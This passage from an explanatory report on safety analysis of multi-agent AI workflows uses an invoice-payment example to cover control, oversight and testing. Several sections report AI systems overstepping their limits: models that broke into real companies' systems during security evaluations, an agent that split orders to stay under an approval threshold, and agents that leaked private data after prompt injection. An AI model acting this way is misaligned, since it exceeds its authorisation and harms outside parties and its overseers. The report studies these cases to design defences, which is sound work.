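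To find such double entries, the analyst asks whether each controller would still make the check if the other did not exist. The analyst can find the answer for an agent in its instructions and traces, but has to interview a person. Two controllers add protection only if each makes the whole check. Otherwise, the row should name one controller that must make the check, and the other's instructions should no longer describe it as somebody else's job. When each controller leaves the check to the other, the fault is the same as a gap in authority between two agents, except that both controllers have the authority and neither uses it.

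Every cell in the row for double payments is filled in, but the analyst finds a problem when comparing them. The payment worker doesn't get its information until the next morning, but the retry comes within 15 minutes.

The problem in the mismatch row is the kind that is easiest to miss when reading a set of instructions, because none of the individual instructions is wrong. The orchestrator treats a task as answered once a mismatch is reported, so nobody is responsible for asking the supplier about it. The company has to name a controller and an owner for this constraint before it can usefully discuss a better design.

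In the row on supplier data, the privacy manager will have to explain any leak but can only write to the IT department and wait. The company can either give the privacy manager the power to suspend the email tool or make the IT manager the owner. An owner does not have to react within seconds, since that is the controller's job, but needs to be able to stop or change the agent.

Software that attributes a failed run to one agent can help fill in the controller column, but it cannot determine who should be responsible for that agent.

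### Testing whether a person can approve

Many companies respond to a risky row by adding a person who approves each action. A simple calculation shows whether that person has enough time. If the workflow produces 400 proposals a day and the finance officer needs two minutes for each, approval takes 800 minutes, or more than 13 hours, which is too much for one officer. If a limit reduces the number sent to the officer to 60, approval takes two hours. Approving all 400 in those two hours would leave 18 seconds for each.

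A daily total can hide a bottleneck. If the 60 proposals all arrive at 16:00 and the bank stops accepting payments at 17:00, the officer has time to read only 30 of them, and the other 30 go out late or unread.

Two minutes is also enough to read a proposal but not to phone a supplier. If a call takes ten minutes, calls for all 60 proposals would take ten hours. If only five proposals involve an unconfirmed account, the calls add 50 minutes, but the officer has to know which five.

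No person reads the 340 proposals a day that fall below the limit, and the €8,400 fraud would have been among them. A fraudster who learns the limit can stay below it. The company could also send the officer any smaller proposal whose account has recently changed. If there are 12 of these a day, reading them takes 24 minutes and phoning the suppliers takes two hours. The officer's work then totals a little over five hours a day, which one person can do if they have few other duties and there is a plan for their absences.

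*The Ineliminable Anchor* also has a formula for how many steps a workflow can take between checks. Let *p* be the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones were, and let τ be the lowest acceptable probability that all the steps since the last check are correct. The largest number of steps is then:

> L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. If each handoff is correct 98% of the time and the company wants at least 90% of stretches to be free of errors, L* is 5. An ordinary invoice takes seven handoffs, so it would need an intermediate check as well as one before the payment. With a target of 85%, L* would be 8, and the check before the payment would be enough. The formula does not account for what an error costs, which is why the paper also calls for checks before irreversible actions. A program can make some of these checks if it can compare the agents'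 messages with an outside source.

An approver who has enough time may still not use their authority. The public register of algorithms stresses that a caseworker in the Dutch municipality, not the tool, has the final say on a claim. De Troya and colleagues describe why this may be a weak safeguard. Caseworkers may trust the tool because it "implements the law". One participant suggested that they may also be short of time and reluctant to disagree with it, since they have to justify any deviation in writing to quality assurance staff.

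Responsibility for correcting the tool is similarly divided. Complaints go to the caseworker who handled the claim. The tool sends incident reports to the contractor that built it, but according to the municipality's own assessment, nobody tracked error rates. Unless someone adds up the complaints, nobody will ask the contractor for a correction. An ombudsman can investigate, but the documents do not describe the legal tests that the tool passed. These scenarios come from workshops with a few participants, not from observed failures, and the researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment. The scenarios do show how a person with the "final say" can be listed in the controller column while the columns for information and time stay nearly empty.

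### The moral crumple zone

An officer who has 18 seconds for each proposal still signs every one, so when a payment goes wrong, the log contains the name of a person who approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this position in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

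Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a control-room light went out when a valve received the command to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. In STPA's terms, the operators' process model was wrong because the feedback was wrong, yet they received much of the blame.

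*The Ineliminable Anchor* argues for giving operators real control rather than removing them, since removing them would leave nobody to object. A sign-off is worth having if the signer has adequate evidence, time and powers. Without these, the signer risks becoming a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The three conditions match columns of the responsibility table, so analysts can use the table to spot a crumple zone before anything goes wrong.

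Good conditions may not be enough. The same paper cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Some people who check AI output miss its errors, and some change correct answers to wrong ones. The company should therefore test its officer as it would test a reviewer agent, by mixing a few known bad proposals in with the good ones.

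Elish's idea can excuse too much. An officer with two minutes, a record of the phone call and the power to refuse has real control, and is responsible for approving without reading. If the officer had only 18 seconds, the manager who set the workload should be held responsible. Blame and liability can fall on different people. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' ordinary mistakes at work, so the officer is more likely to lose a job or a reputation than to pay €8,400. Professionals who sign in their own name, such as doctors, may face greater personal risk.

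### Agents with different owners

The company can choose an owner for each of its own agents, but not for the supplier's agent. If a row relies on the supplier's agent to filter out forged notices, the company therefore has no power over that row's controller.

The safest approach is to word the constraint so that the company can meet it on its own. For example, the company can follow the rule "The company pays no new account until it has confirmed the account by phone" even if the supplier's agent forwards every forgery it receives. The company can then add a contract with the supplier. The contract might require a named employee to sign every change of bank details and each firm to warn the other of a suspected fraud within a day. It can also settle who bears a loss. The contract should not be the only entry in the row, because it compensates the company after a payment has gone to the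 wrong account but does not prevent such payments.

### Tests that reached real companies

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google ran into this problem in 2026. Each had used Irregular, a security-testing firm, to measure how well its models could break into simulated computer systems. The test machines were supposed to have no internet access, but some did, and models entered the systems of real companies.

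Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. A review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model had gained access to outside systems, at three organisations in total. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, an error it attributes to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. It writes that neither side knew the connection was open.

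Meta puts more of the fault on the contractor, Irregular. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by the firm. Irregular answered that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and that it involved no "sandbox escape", meaning that no model had broken out of a closed environment. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available". OpenAI's account, quoted in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026), adds that a fictional target had the same name as a real website.

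Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after a newspaper reported it. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that its model mistook three real companies for authorised targets in May but stopped when it found out. Google also said that no damage resulted. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google saw no need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked, and that Irregular told all the affected laboratories in late July.

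These accounts are enough to fill in part of a responsibility table for the tests.

| Duty | Who could perform it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the test machines off the internet | Irregular, which provided the test environments | A configuration error left access open |
| Confirm the isolation before a test | Irregular and the laboratory | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that access was open |
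| Watch the runs | Irregular and the laboratory | Anthropic found incidents dating back to April in a review that began on 23 July |
| Warn the outside companies | Irregular and the laboratory | Anthropic notified them on 27 July but could reach only two of three; Google says it made sure that all three of its cases knew |
| Warn other laboratories | Irregular, which knew its own clients | It did so in late July |

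The rows on isolation and on monitoring the runs each list two controllers, as the row on large payments does. Anthropic writes that either side could have checked the access paths, monitored the runs as they happened or read the records more thoroughly. The warning to other laboratories had only one natural controller, because a laboratory could find the fault in its own tests but could not know whose models had run in the same faulty environments.

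Anthropic decided to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good rule when a constraint is assigned to two parties, because each then does the whole check. The rule settles who will act without deciding who is liable.

Liability is still unsettled. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, lists it among the unanswered questions, along with disclosure standards. At the time, Irregular would not say whether other clients had been affected by the same problem. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the firm's later findings still omitted the number of incidents. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre,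 said a mainstream security company could face lawsuits and regulatory action for similar mistakes.

Some of the parties have since begun to divide the duties more clearly. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests. Constraints other than isolation also need a controller, because when testers give a model internet access, somebody has to control what it does with that access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a model took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

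EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) suggests that companies buying AI models ask which outside evaluators test a model and how the contracts allocate responsibility, liability and indemnification (a promise to cover another party's losses).

### Guidance from Singapore

Scientists, officials and company researchers met in Singapore in May 2026, where they agreed on research priorities for AI safety and also published ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Principle 6, on multi-agent stability, covers failures that arise from interactions between agents and sets out different responsibilities for developers and deployers.

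Developers should set the rules by which agents delegate tasks and share context. They should also analyse how errors could spread, accumulate, loop back or affect several agents through a shared component. Deployers should configure the agents within the developers' limits and test how they behave together, even if each agent has passed its own safety tests. In the invoice workflow, the deployer would be responsible for the test with a forged notice.

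The principle also lists shared duties, such as designing controls for the whole system and testing across deployments that use the same models or tools. These are sensible aims, but a shared duty remains assigned to more than one party until somebody takes the lead. Principle 10, on human oversight, is more specific about one such case. When agents work across organisations or delegate to subagents, whoever runs the orchestration should keep oversight coherent along the whole chain. In the invoice example, the company runs the orchestration. The principles are guidance, and their drafters describe them as exploratory.

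Singapore's government launched its own guidance in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the digital ministry, MDDI, describes it as recommendations for organisations that deploy agents. According to the law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, people remain accountable under the framework for what agents do. CMS's summary adds that organisations should allocate responsibilities internally and with outside parties, and tie each agent to a user or department that authorises its actions. Naming a department in the owner column is weaker than naming a person, because everyone in the department may expect a colleague to act.

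The framework also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour and at limits that users set. By that standard, a payment to a changed account should have approval whatever its amount. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update on 20 May added practices and case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

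### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law and divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Most of the duties below apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide on welfare benefits.

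| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assigns people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
| Instructions | Writes them | Follows them |
| Records | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitoring | Collects and analyses data on performance after the sale | Watches the system in use and reports serious incidents |

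An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

This division closely matches the responsibility table. The provider has to make intervention possible, and the deployer has to assign someone who can intervene. The Act does not set a minimum time per decision, so a deployer could appoint a trained officer with full authority and still send them 400 proposals a day. Whether "support" includes enough time to review them is a matter of interpretation.

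Paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company in the example can copy the Act's division of responsibility but is not bound by it. If the company built the workflow itself, it would hold both roles and would have to write both columns for its own staff. The maker of the underlying language model has separate duties, such as giving documentation to companies that build on the model.

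The supplier is in the same position with its own agent. The Act's two roles, provider and deployer, describe people's relation to a system they build or use, so neither role applies between two firms whose agents only exchange messages. The firms' contract and national law, rather than the Act, determine who must repay the €8,400.

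## Turning scenarios into requirements and design changes

Once every constraint has a controller and an owner, the company has to change the workflow so that each controller can enforce its constraint. The analyst inverts a loss scenario to get a constraint. The constraint becomes a requirement when it specifies the part that must act and an event that a tester can observe. The designers choose a change only once they have a requirement for it to meet.

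In the double release, the bank's reply comes late, the orchestrator treats the payment as failed, and a second payment follows. The constraint is that the company pays each invoice only once. Testers can't check this constraint as written because it doesn't specify which part refuses the second payment or how that part recognises the invoice. The requirement is therefore that the bank connection passes on at most one payment order for each supplier and invoice number, even after a timeout or a restart. A tester can check this by sending two requests for the same invoice and counting the orders that reach the bank. "The payment worker must be certain that the invoice is unpaid" would be a poor requirement because a tester can't observe whether the worker is certain.

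| Loss scenario | Constraint | Requirement | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS1: double release (H2) | SC1: the company pays each invoice only once | R1: the bank connection passes on at most one order per supplier and invoice number, even after a timeout or restart | D1: one payment key per invoice |
| LS2: payment during a change of details (H1) | SC2: no money goes to an account the company has not confirmed | R2: the account in use changes only in the step that stores a confirmation, made by calling a number on file before the notice came | D2: a separate field for the new account |
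| LS3: supplier's message taken as an instruction (H1) | SC3: text from outside the company cannot change the account in use | R3: no agent's login can write to the field that holds the account in use | D3: the records worker loses that permission |

The labels preserve the links between the entries. A year later, a developer may want to remove the separate field because it delays genuine changes. The developer can trace D2 back to the morning when a payment went out 25 minutes before the phone call, and see what the field prevents. One requirement can address several scenarios. R2 also helps with LS3, because a forged notice does no harm while its account number is held for confirmation.

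### Four kinds of change, in order of preference

Safety engineers have long preferred to remove a hazard, or to guard against it if they can't remove it, and to warn people about it only if they can do neither. The same order of preference works for language-model agents.

| Preference | Change | Example for a double release | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the interaction | One program releases all payments, one at a time | Less work in parallel |
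| 2 | Make the unsafe combination impossible outside the model | The bank connection refuses a second order with the same key | Engineering time, and refusals of legitimate exceptions |
| 3 | Detect and undo | A nightly comparison with the bank statement finds the duplicate, and the company asks for a refund | Staff time, and losses nobody can reverse |
| 4 | Instruct the agents | The payment worker's prompt forbids paying twice | Almost nothing to write, but no guarantee |

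Allowing only one program to release payments causes little delay on a normal day, when 400 payments at five seconds each take 33 minutes. If the bank takes two minutes to answer each one, they take more than 13 hours. The restriction stops two copies of the payment worker from racing each other, but if that program loses the bank's reply, it can still send the same payment again.

Using fewer agents also removes interactions. The company could eliminate two handoffs by replacing the records worker with a program that stores each notice. Merging all five agents into one would go too far, because the same agent that reads forged notices could then make payments. Accounting departments divide these tasks between people for the same reason.

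The payment key prevents duplicate payments that the single writer would still allow. Code builds the key from the supplier's number and the invoice number, and the bank connection stores it before sending the order. A second request with the same key gets the result of the first. The key must not contain the proposal number, because an orchestrator that re-plans creates a new proposal for the same invoice. The drawback is that when the company pays an invoice in instalments, the bank connection refuses the second instalment until somebody issues another key.

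To handle a change of account details, the designers could block all payments to a supplier until the company has confirmed the new account. With the separate field in D2, the old account instead stays in use until a staff member records the confirmation, and a program then switches to the new one in a single step. The payment worker can therefore never read an unconfirmed number. If the supplier really has closed its old account, a payment may bounce and arrive late (H3), but this is less harmful than paying a thief.

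Restricting the records worker's permissions prevents it from acting on the supplier's message, "our account has changed," even if the orchestrator treats the message as an order and passes it on. This works only if the agents have separate logins.

A structured handoff form would have kept the words "not yet confirmed". The form has a required field for the account's status that defaults to "unconfirmed". Code copies the value from the supplier records, because an agent could enter the wrong one. Forms also handle unusual cases badly, and adding a free-text box for those cases allows instructions back into the handoff.

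Detecting and undoing errors suits those that the company can reverse, such as a duplicate payment, which an honest supplier will usually refund or deduct from the next invoice. It is weak for H1 and H4, because a fraudster will have moved the money before the nightly comparison and nobody can recall supplier data from a stranger's inbox.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* is useful for generating options before ranking them because it lists four aims for a control: prevent the hazard, make it less likely, make it less likely to cause a loss, and limit the loss. The paper's example is an app that recommends hiking trails. A language model helped the researchers find 10 to 15 possible designs for each hazard they explored, but some were impractical or too expensive, so developers still had to choose. For an agent's own actions, an instruction in a prompt can serve only the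 second aim, because it makes an unsafe action less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Whether to split the work at all

Developers disagree about how far to take the first option. Two companies published their positions a day apart in June 2025.

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, written for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, Yan (2025) argues against splitting work among agents. In his example, an orchestrator divides the job of copying the game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds a background in the style of Super Mario, and another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Giving both the full task reduces misunderstandings, but their styles may still clash because neither can see the other's choices. Every action includes unstated decisions, and separate agents make them differently. Yan's default is therefore a single agent that works in sequence. For very long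 jobs, he adds a model that compresses the history, which he admits is hard to get right. The orchestrator in the invoice workflow failed at this task when it wrote its summary.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that sends subagents to search in parallel. On the company's internal research test, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answer by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed.

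Anthropic also reported failures and high token use. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions. After one vague instruction about a semiconductor shortage, two subagents did the same research on current supply chains while a third studied the 2021 car-chip crisis. Multi-agent runs used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and single agents about four times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. The company attributes the benefit mainly to these extra tokens, so the 90.2% figure is weak evidence that dividing the work itself helps. When Kim, Gu and colleagues gave single agents and teams equal budgets, teams did no better on average.

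Anthropic's and Yan's positions were closer than the title *Don't Build Multi-Agents* suggests. Anthropic used subagents to gather information and warned against using teams of agents for most coding and other tasks in which agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. Yan accepted subagents that only answer questions.

Both companies have since refined their advice. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, recommends starting with one agent. It reports that some teams spent months on elaborate designs before finding that better prompts for a single agent worked just as well. Several agents help when irrelevant material would crowd one agent's input, when tasks can run in parallel, or when agents need different tools or instructions. Multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent. The post also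 advises dividing work by the information it needs rather than by type of task. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work.

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends the simplest pattern that could work. In October 2026 Anthropic advised developers on when to merge subagents back into the main agent, since using fewer can improve quality and reduce cost and delay. The company still works with large teams, and in November it reported that 1,000 agents with a shared database and layered safety controls had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

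Cognition has moved the other way, towards limited use of teams. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that teams work when several agents contribute ideas but only one writes. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. These are the company's own figures, and Yan does not report how many bugs the reviewer misses. Devin can now act as a manager that splits large tasks among child agents, which partly departs from the single-writer rule. Yan still considers networks of agents that negotiate freely "mostly a distraction".

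Anthropic and Yan still differ on what a reviewer should know. Anthropic says a code reviewer loses context when it doesn't know how the code came about, though it favours separate verifiers that need only run tests. Yan found that review worked best when the reviewer started with none of the writer's context, because it had less to read and questioned more. The right choice depends on what the missing context contains. An invoice reviewer does not need the orchestrator's reasons for proposing a payment, but it does need to know whether somebody has phoned the supplier.

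Yan also notes that several impressive demonstrations with many agents, such as building a web browser, had a simple test of success. A formal proof has one too, since a program can check it. There is no such test for paying the right supplier, because the decisive evidence comes from a phone call. For the invoice workflow, the points on which the companies agree suggest keeping the parallel matching workers, which only read, and having one program write to the supplier records and another release payments.

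### Moving control out of the model

Instructions come last in the order of preference because they are text, like nearly everything else in a model's input. A forged notice can contradict an instruction, a summary can drop it, and the model may follow it in one run but not in the next. Doshi and colleagues similarly note that safeguards that are themselves language models catch more attacks, but that a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once. By contrast, a bank connection that refuses repeated keys does so however persuasive the request is.

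Jha and colleagues tested the same procedure as a program and as a prompt. Their fault-finding agents follow symptoms through a map of which computer services depend on which. In their system, EoG (Explanations over Graphs), an ordinary program selects the next service to examine, stores every finding, and ends the search when no findings are left to pass on or the budget runs out. The model receives the evidence for one service at a time and labels the service healthy, a symptom, the origin of the fault, or undecided. If the label keeps changing, the program sets it to undecided, which prevents an endless loop.

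In the comparison, a conventional agent received the same procedure in its prompt and had to carry it out itself. The table shows how many of the true causes each version identified in at least two of three runs.

| Model | Conventional agent | Procedure in the prompt | Program in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 2.9% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 0% | 94.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 0% | 88.6% |

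Prompting the agents with the procedure made them less consistent than they were without it. GPT-5.1 found 40% of the causes at least once, up from 22.9%, but seldom repeated its success. The conventional agents had more tools than EoG, so a lack of tools doesn't explain the difference. Most of the gain came from the program's control of the search. GPT-5.1 still reached 82.9% when the researchers removed the feature that sends the model back to earlier services after new evidence. Program control more than doubled GPT-5.1's input but reduced Gemini 3 Flash's by over a third.

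The experiment covered 35 scenarios in one field, and none involved payments or a team of agents. The procedure was also much longer than a rule such as "hold payments to unconfirmed accounts", which a model would probably follow more often. So the results are good evidence against using a prompt to run a complicated process, but weaker evidence about short instructions.

In the invoice workflow, a program could store each invoice's status and allow only certain changes, such as from "matched" to "proposed". It could also mark the job finished only when every due invoice was paid or on a named person's list, rather than relying on the orchestrator's final report. The agents would still read invoices and write questions to suppliers.

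Anthropic gives a smaller example of a stopping rule outside the model. Its sample code lets a coding agent try three times to satisfy a verifier and raises an error if all three attempts fail. The verifier is another agent, so the code limits the number of attempts, but a model still judges whether each one passes.

Instructions are still worth writing. A clear prompt means the bank connection has to refuse fewer requests, and it can direct the payment worker to report a refusal instead of looking for another way to pay.

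### From STPA to rules on tool use

Doshi and colleagues propose a way to turn the results of STPA into rules that a program can enforce on an agent's tools. Such rules can stop unsafe combinations of tool calls. In a case the researchers cite, an outsider planted instructions that led an agent to read private files on GitHub and then publish their contents.

Their example is the calendar agent that disclosed its user's medical appointment. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. The analysis gives two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential details of the event, unless the user authorises more, and the agent must promptly notify the other attendees of every change.

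A model could interpret words such as "essential" and "promptly" in many ways, so the researchers turn each requirement into a specification. The first becomes a rule on data flows. Event details are private from anyone not attending, information derived from private details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. The second becomes a rule on the order of tool calls, which requires the agent to send one email to every attendee directly after each change. A program outside the agent would use four kinds of rule to check each call before it runs.

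| Kind of rule | Calendar agent | Possible use with invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private data may not go into an email | Text from a supplier may not go into the field for the account in use |
| Require | An email to each attendee follows every change | A request for a phone call follows every notice of a new account |
| Allow | The first notification to each attendee needs no approval | A matched invoice may go to an account that the company has confirmed |
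| Ask a person | The user decides whether to include private information | A staff member confirms a new account |

The last kind uses up people's limited time, so the designers should reserve it for decisions that could lead to a real loss.

To apply the rules, the program needs labels showing which data are private and which tools can send them outside the company. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, but its labels are few and optional. Doshi and colleagues would require every tool to have labels for what it can do, how confidential its data are and whether its output is trustworthy. The program could then block private data from any tool that writes outside the company, and ask the user when a label is "unsure".

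The researchers tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic and searching for sequences of events that violate its requirements. Without the proposed rules, the search quickly found a sequence in which private data reached an external email. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants.

This shows that the rules are consistent and can block the leak without making the agent useless, but only within the model and for sequences up to the length Alloy searched. The analysis did not use a language model or a real calendar. The program to intercept tool calls and the tests of how often users would have to answer questions were still only planned. The result also depends on correct labels. If a tool labels a medical appointment "public", the email will disclose it even if every rule works as designed.

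Rules can also conflict. One cautious option in the paper blocks all emails after the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent must list events to find a clash and send emails after resolving it, so it could not complete its job with both requirements in force. An invoice workflow with dozens of rules would need the same kind of search, both for harmful sequences of actions and for sequences that remain possible under the rules.

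### A lock that nobody releases

Each change adds control actions, so the analyst has to repeat the relevant steps of STPA. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* repeats them for its hiking app and finds that the new monitoring dashboard was naive, because nothing ensured that an operator would look at it regularly or notice a problem.

Suppose the company chooses the lock for changes of bank details because its supplier database has no room for a second account. On Monday a notice arrives, and a program stores the new number and locks payments to that supplier. The records worker crashes before it can ask a staff member to phone. On Thursday three invoices fall due. The payment worker finds the lock and reports "stopped" for each, and the orchestrator files the tasks as answered. The lock has kept money from going to an unconfirmed account, as its designers intended, but nobody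 is going to release it, so the invoices stay unpaid (H3). An outsider could deliberately cause the same result by sending false notices.

The third step of STPA finds this and several related problems.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The program does not lock payments when the notice is in an attachment it cannot read | H1 |
| Given when it should not be | The program locks payments when a supplier has changed only its postal address | H3 |
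| Given too late | The program locks payments when the payment worker has already read the new account number | H1 |
| Stopped too soon | The lock ends when nobody has phoned the supplier | H1 |
| Held too long | The lock stays on when the supplier has already confirmed the account | H3 |

Letting the lock expire after a day would bring back H1, because the unconfirmed number is already in the records. A safer requirement is that a lock never expires by itself. After one working day, a program puts the supplier and its due invoices on the accounts manager's list, and the manager has to record a decision before the earliest due date. The manager can have somebody make the call, or pay the last confirmed account. The analyst gives the new scenario and requirement their own labels and links them to the lock. The analyst also needs to recheck the manager's row in the responsibility table, since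 a list that nobody has time to read would repeat the dashboard's fault.

The payment key can fail in a similar way. If the bank connection stores a key and crashes before sending the order, it will treat every later request with that key as a repeat, and the supplier will never get its money. The connection has to record whether the bank has accepted the order. If the record doesn't show this, the connection should look up the key at the bank and resend the order with the same key only if the bank has no such payment. Resending is safe only if the bank's records are up to date or the bank rejects repeated keys.

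## Testing the analysis and keeping it current

Suppose the accounts manager has to decide whether the company can rely on the analysis. The analyst's control structure, loss scenarios and requirements are neatly documented, but neatness is weak evidence that the analysis is reliable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, criticises "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", such as audits and paperwork that nobody has linked to safer outcomes. The manager should ask whether each arrow in the control structure exists in the running workflow, whether each constraint holds when a handoff goes wrong, and how anyone would notice that an assumption had failed.

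### Arrows, constraints and assumptions

The analyst should be able to show the manager a traced message for each arrow. For large workflows, a program can help collect these messages. MAScope, the program in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, uses a language model to extract relations from a trace, such as one agent controlling another or reading from a shared store. The model has to cite a passage for each relation, and ordinary code checks the citation. MAScope extracts at most 24 relations per trace, so a large workflow takes several traces. It also can't confirm an arrow that wasn't used in the traced run, so the analyst has to stage a run that uses it.

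To test a constraint, the tester deletes, delays, repeats or alters a message at a handoff, and then observes the workflow's output.

| Constraint | Fault | The test passes if |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays each invoice only once (H2) | The tester withholds the bank's reply, so the orchestrator assigns the payment again | One order reaches the bank |
| No money goes to an unconfirmed account (H1) | The tester puts an unconfirmed account number into the payment proposal | No order for that account reaches the bank |
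| Text from outside cannot change the account in use (H1) | The tester adds "replace the account on file" to the matching worker's comments | The account in use stays the same |
| Somebody settles each mismatch before the due date (H3) | The tester deletes the matching worker's suggestion to ask the supplier | The invoice appears on a named person's list in time |

Assumptions need a different check because they can be true when tested and false a month later. For each one, the analyst records what sign would show that it has failed and the name of the person who watches for that sign.

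| Assumption | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| The phone number on file belongs to the supplier | The number changed shortly before the bank account did |
| The finance officer gets about 60 proposals a day | The count rises, or approvals start to take a few seconds each |
| Agents do not split payments to avoid the €10,000 limit | Several proposals for one supplier fall just below the limit |
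| Only the orchestrator creates matching workers | A matching worker is active that the orchestrator's log does not list |

Reid and colleagues give an invented example similar to the assumption about split payments. One agent has to keep a shop's shelves full, and another has to keep cash free. The second requires the finance chief's approval for every order above $10,000, and the first responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999.

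### One fault test, worked through

The test for unconfirmed accounts recreates the Tuesday when the payment worker paid a thief. The company has since given new accounts a separate field. The tester checks whether the payment worker might still send money to a wrong account number in a proposal.

The tester sets up a copy of the workflow with test suppliers and a simulated bank. Software between the orchestrator and the payment worker replaces the account number on the proposal with the one from a forged notice and shortens the message to "Bank details changed". A run fails if an order to pay that account reaches the simulated bank.

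Before counting anything, the tester runs the same fault on the old design, in which the records already hold the forged number. The payment should go out. If it doesn't, the fault is too weak to cause the loss, and a clean result on the new design would not be evidence that the design prevents it. The tester also runs the new design without the fault to confirm that it still pays ordinary invoices, because a workflow that made no payments would pass every test for H1.

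If runs are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and 300 runs, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A company that sees no failure in 300 runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, when none of *n* runs fails, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

| Runs, all without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
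|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. After a repair, the company has to start the test again and can't just drop the failed run and keep the other 299.

Making the runs independent is the hard part. Each run has to start with clean records and memory, or agents could read a warning stored in an earlier run. Repeating one forged notice 300 times tests only that notice. If the tester writes 30 notices and runs each ten times, and the outcome depends mostly on the wording, the 300 runs provide little more information than 30 independent runs, for which the limit is 9.5%. Varying the supplier, amount and wording in every run is better.

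The 1% also applies only to runs that contain the fault. If a wrong number reached the payment worker by accident in one account change out of 50, the limit for all changes would be 0.02%. This calculation doesn't work for fraud, because a fraudster causes the fault on purpose.

Hundreds of similar runs add little when ordinary code enforces a constraint, because the bank connection will reject a repeated key the same way each time. The tester learns more from a few edge cases, such as a crash between storing the key and sending the order, or two requests that arrive together.

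### From simulation to staged release

A test result is useful only if it supports the decision based on it. Reid and colleagues call this validity and distinguish five kinds. The right-hand column applies them to the invoice workflow.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | With invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tests cover the relevant cases? | Do some forged notices change the phone number as well as the account? |
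| Criterion | Do the results agree with a trusted standard or a real outcome? | Do the agents that fail most in tests also need the most corrections in use? |
| Construct | Does the test measure what it is meant to measure? | Does "account checked" count phone calls, or only comparisons of two copies? |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Does a result from tidy test invoices hold for crooked scans? |
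| Consequential | What happens if people act on a wrong result? | How much could the company lose before anyone noticed? |

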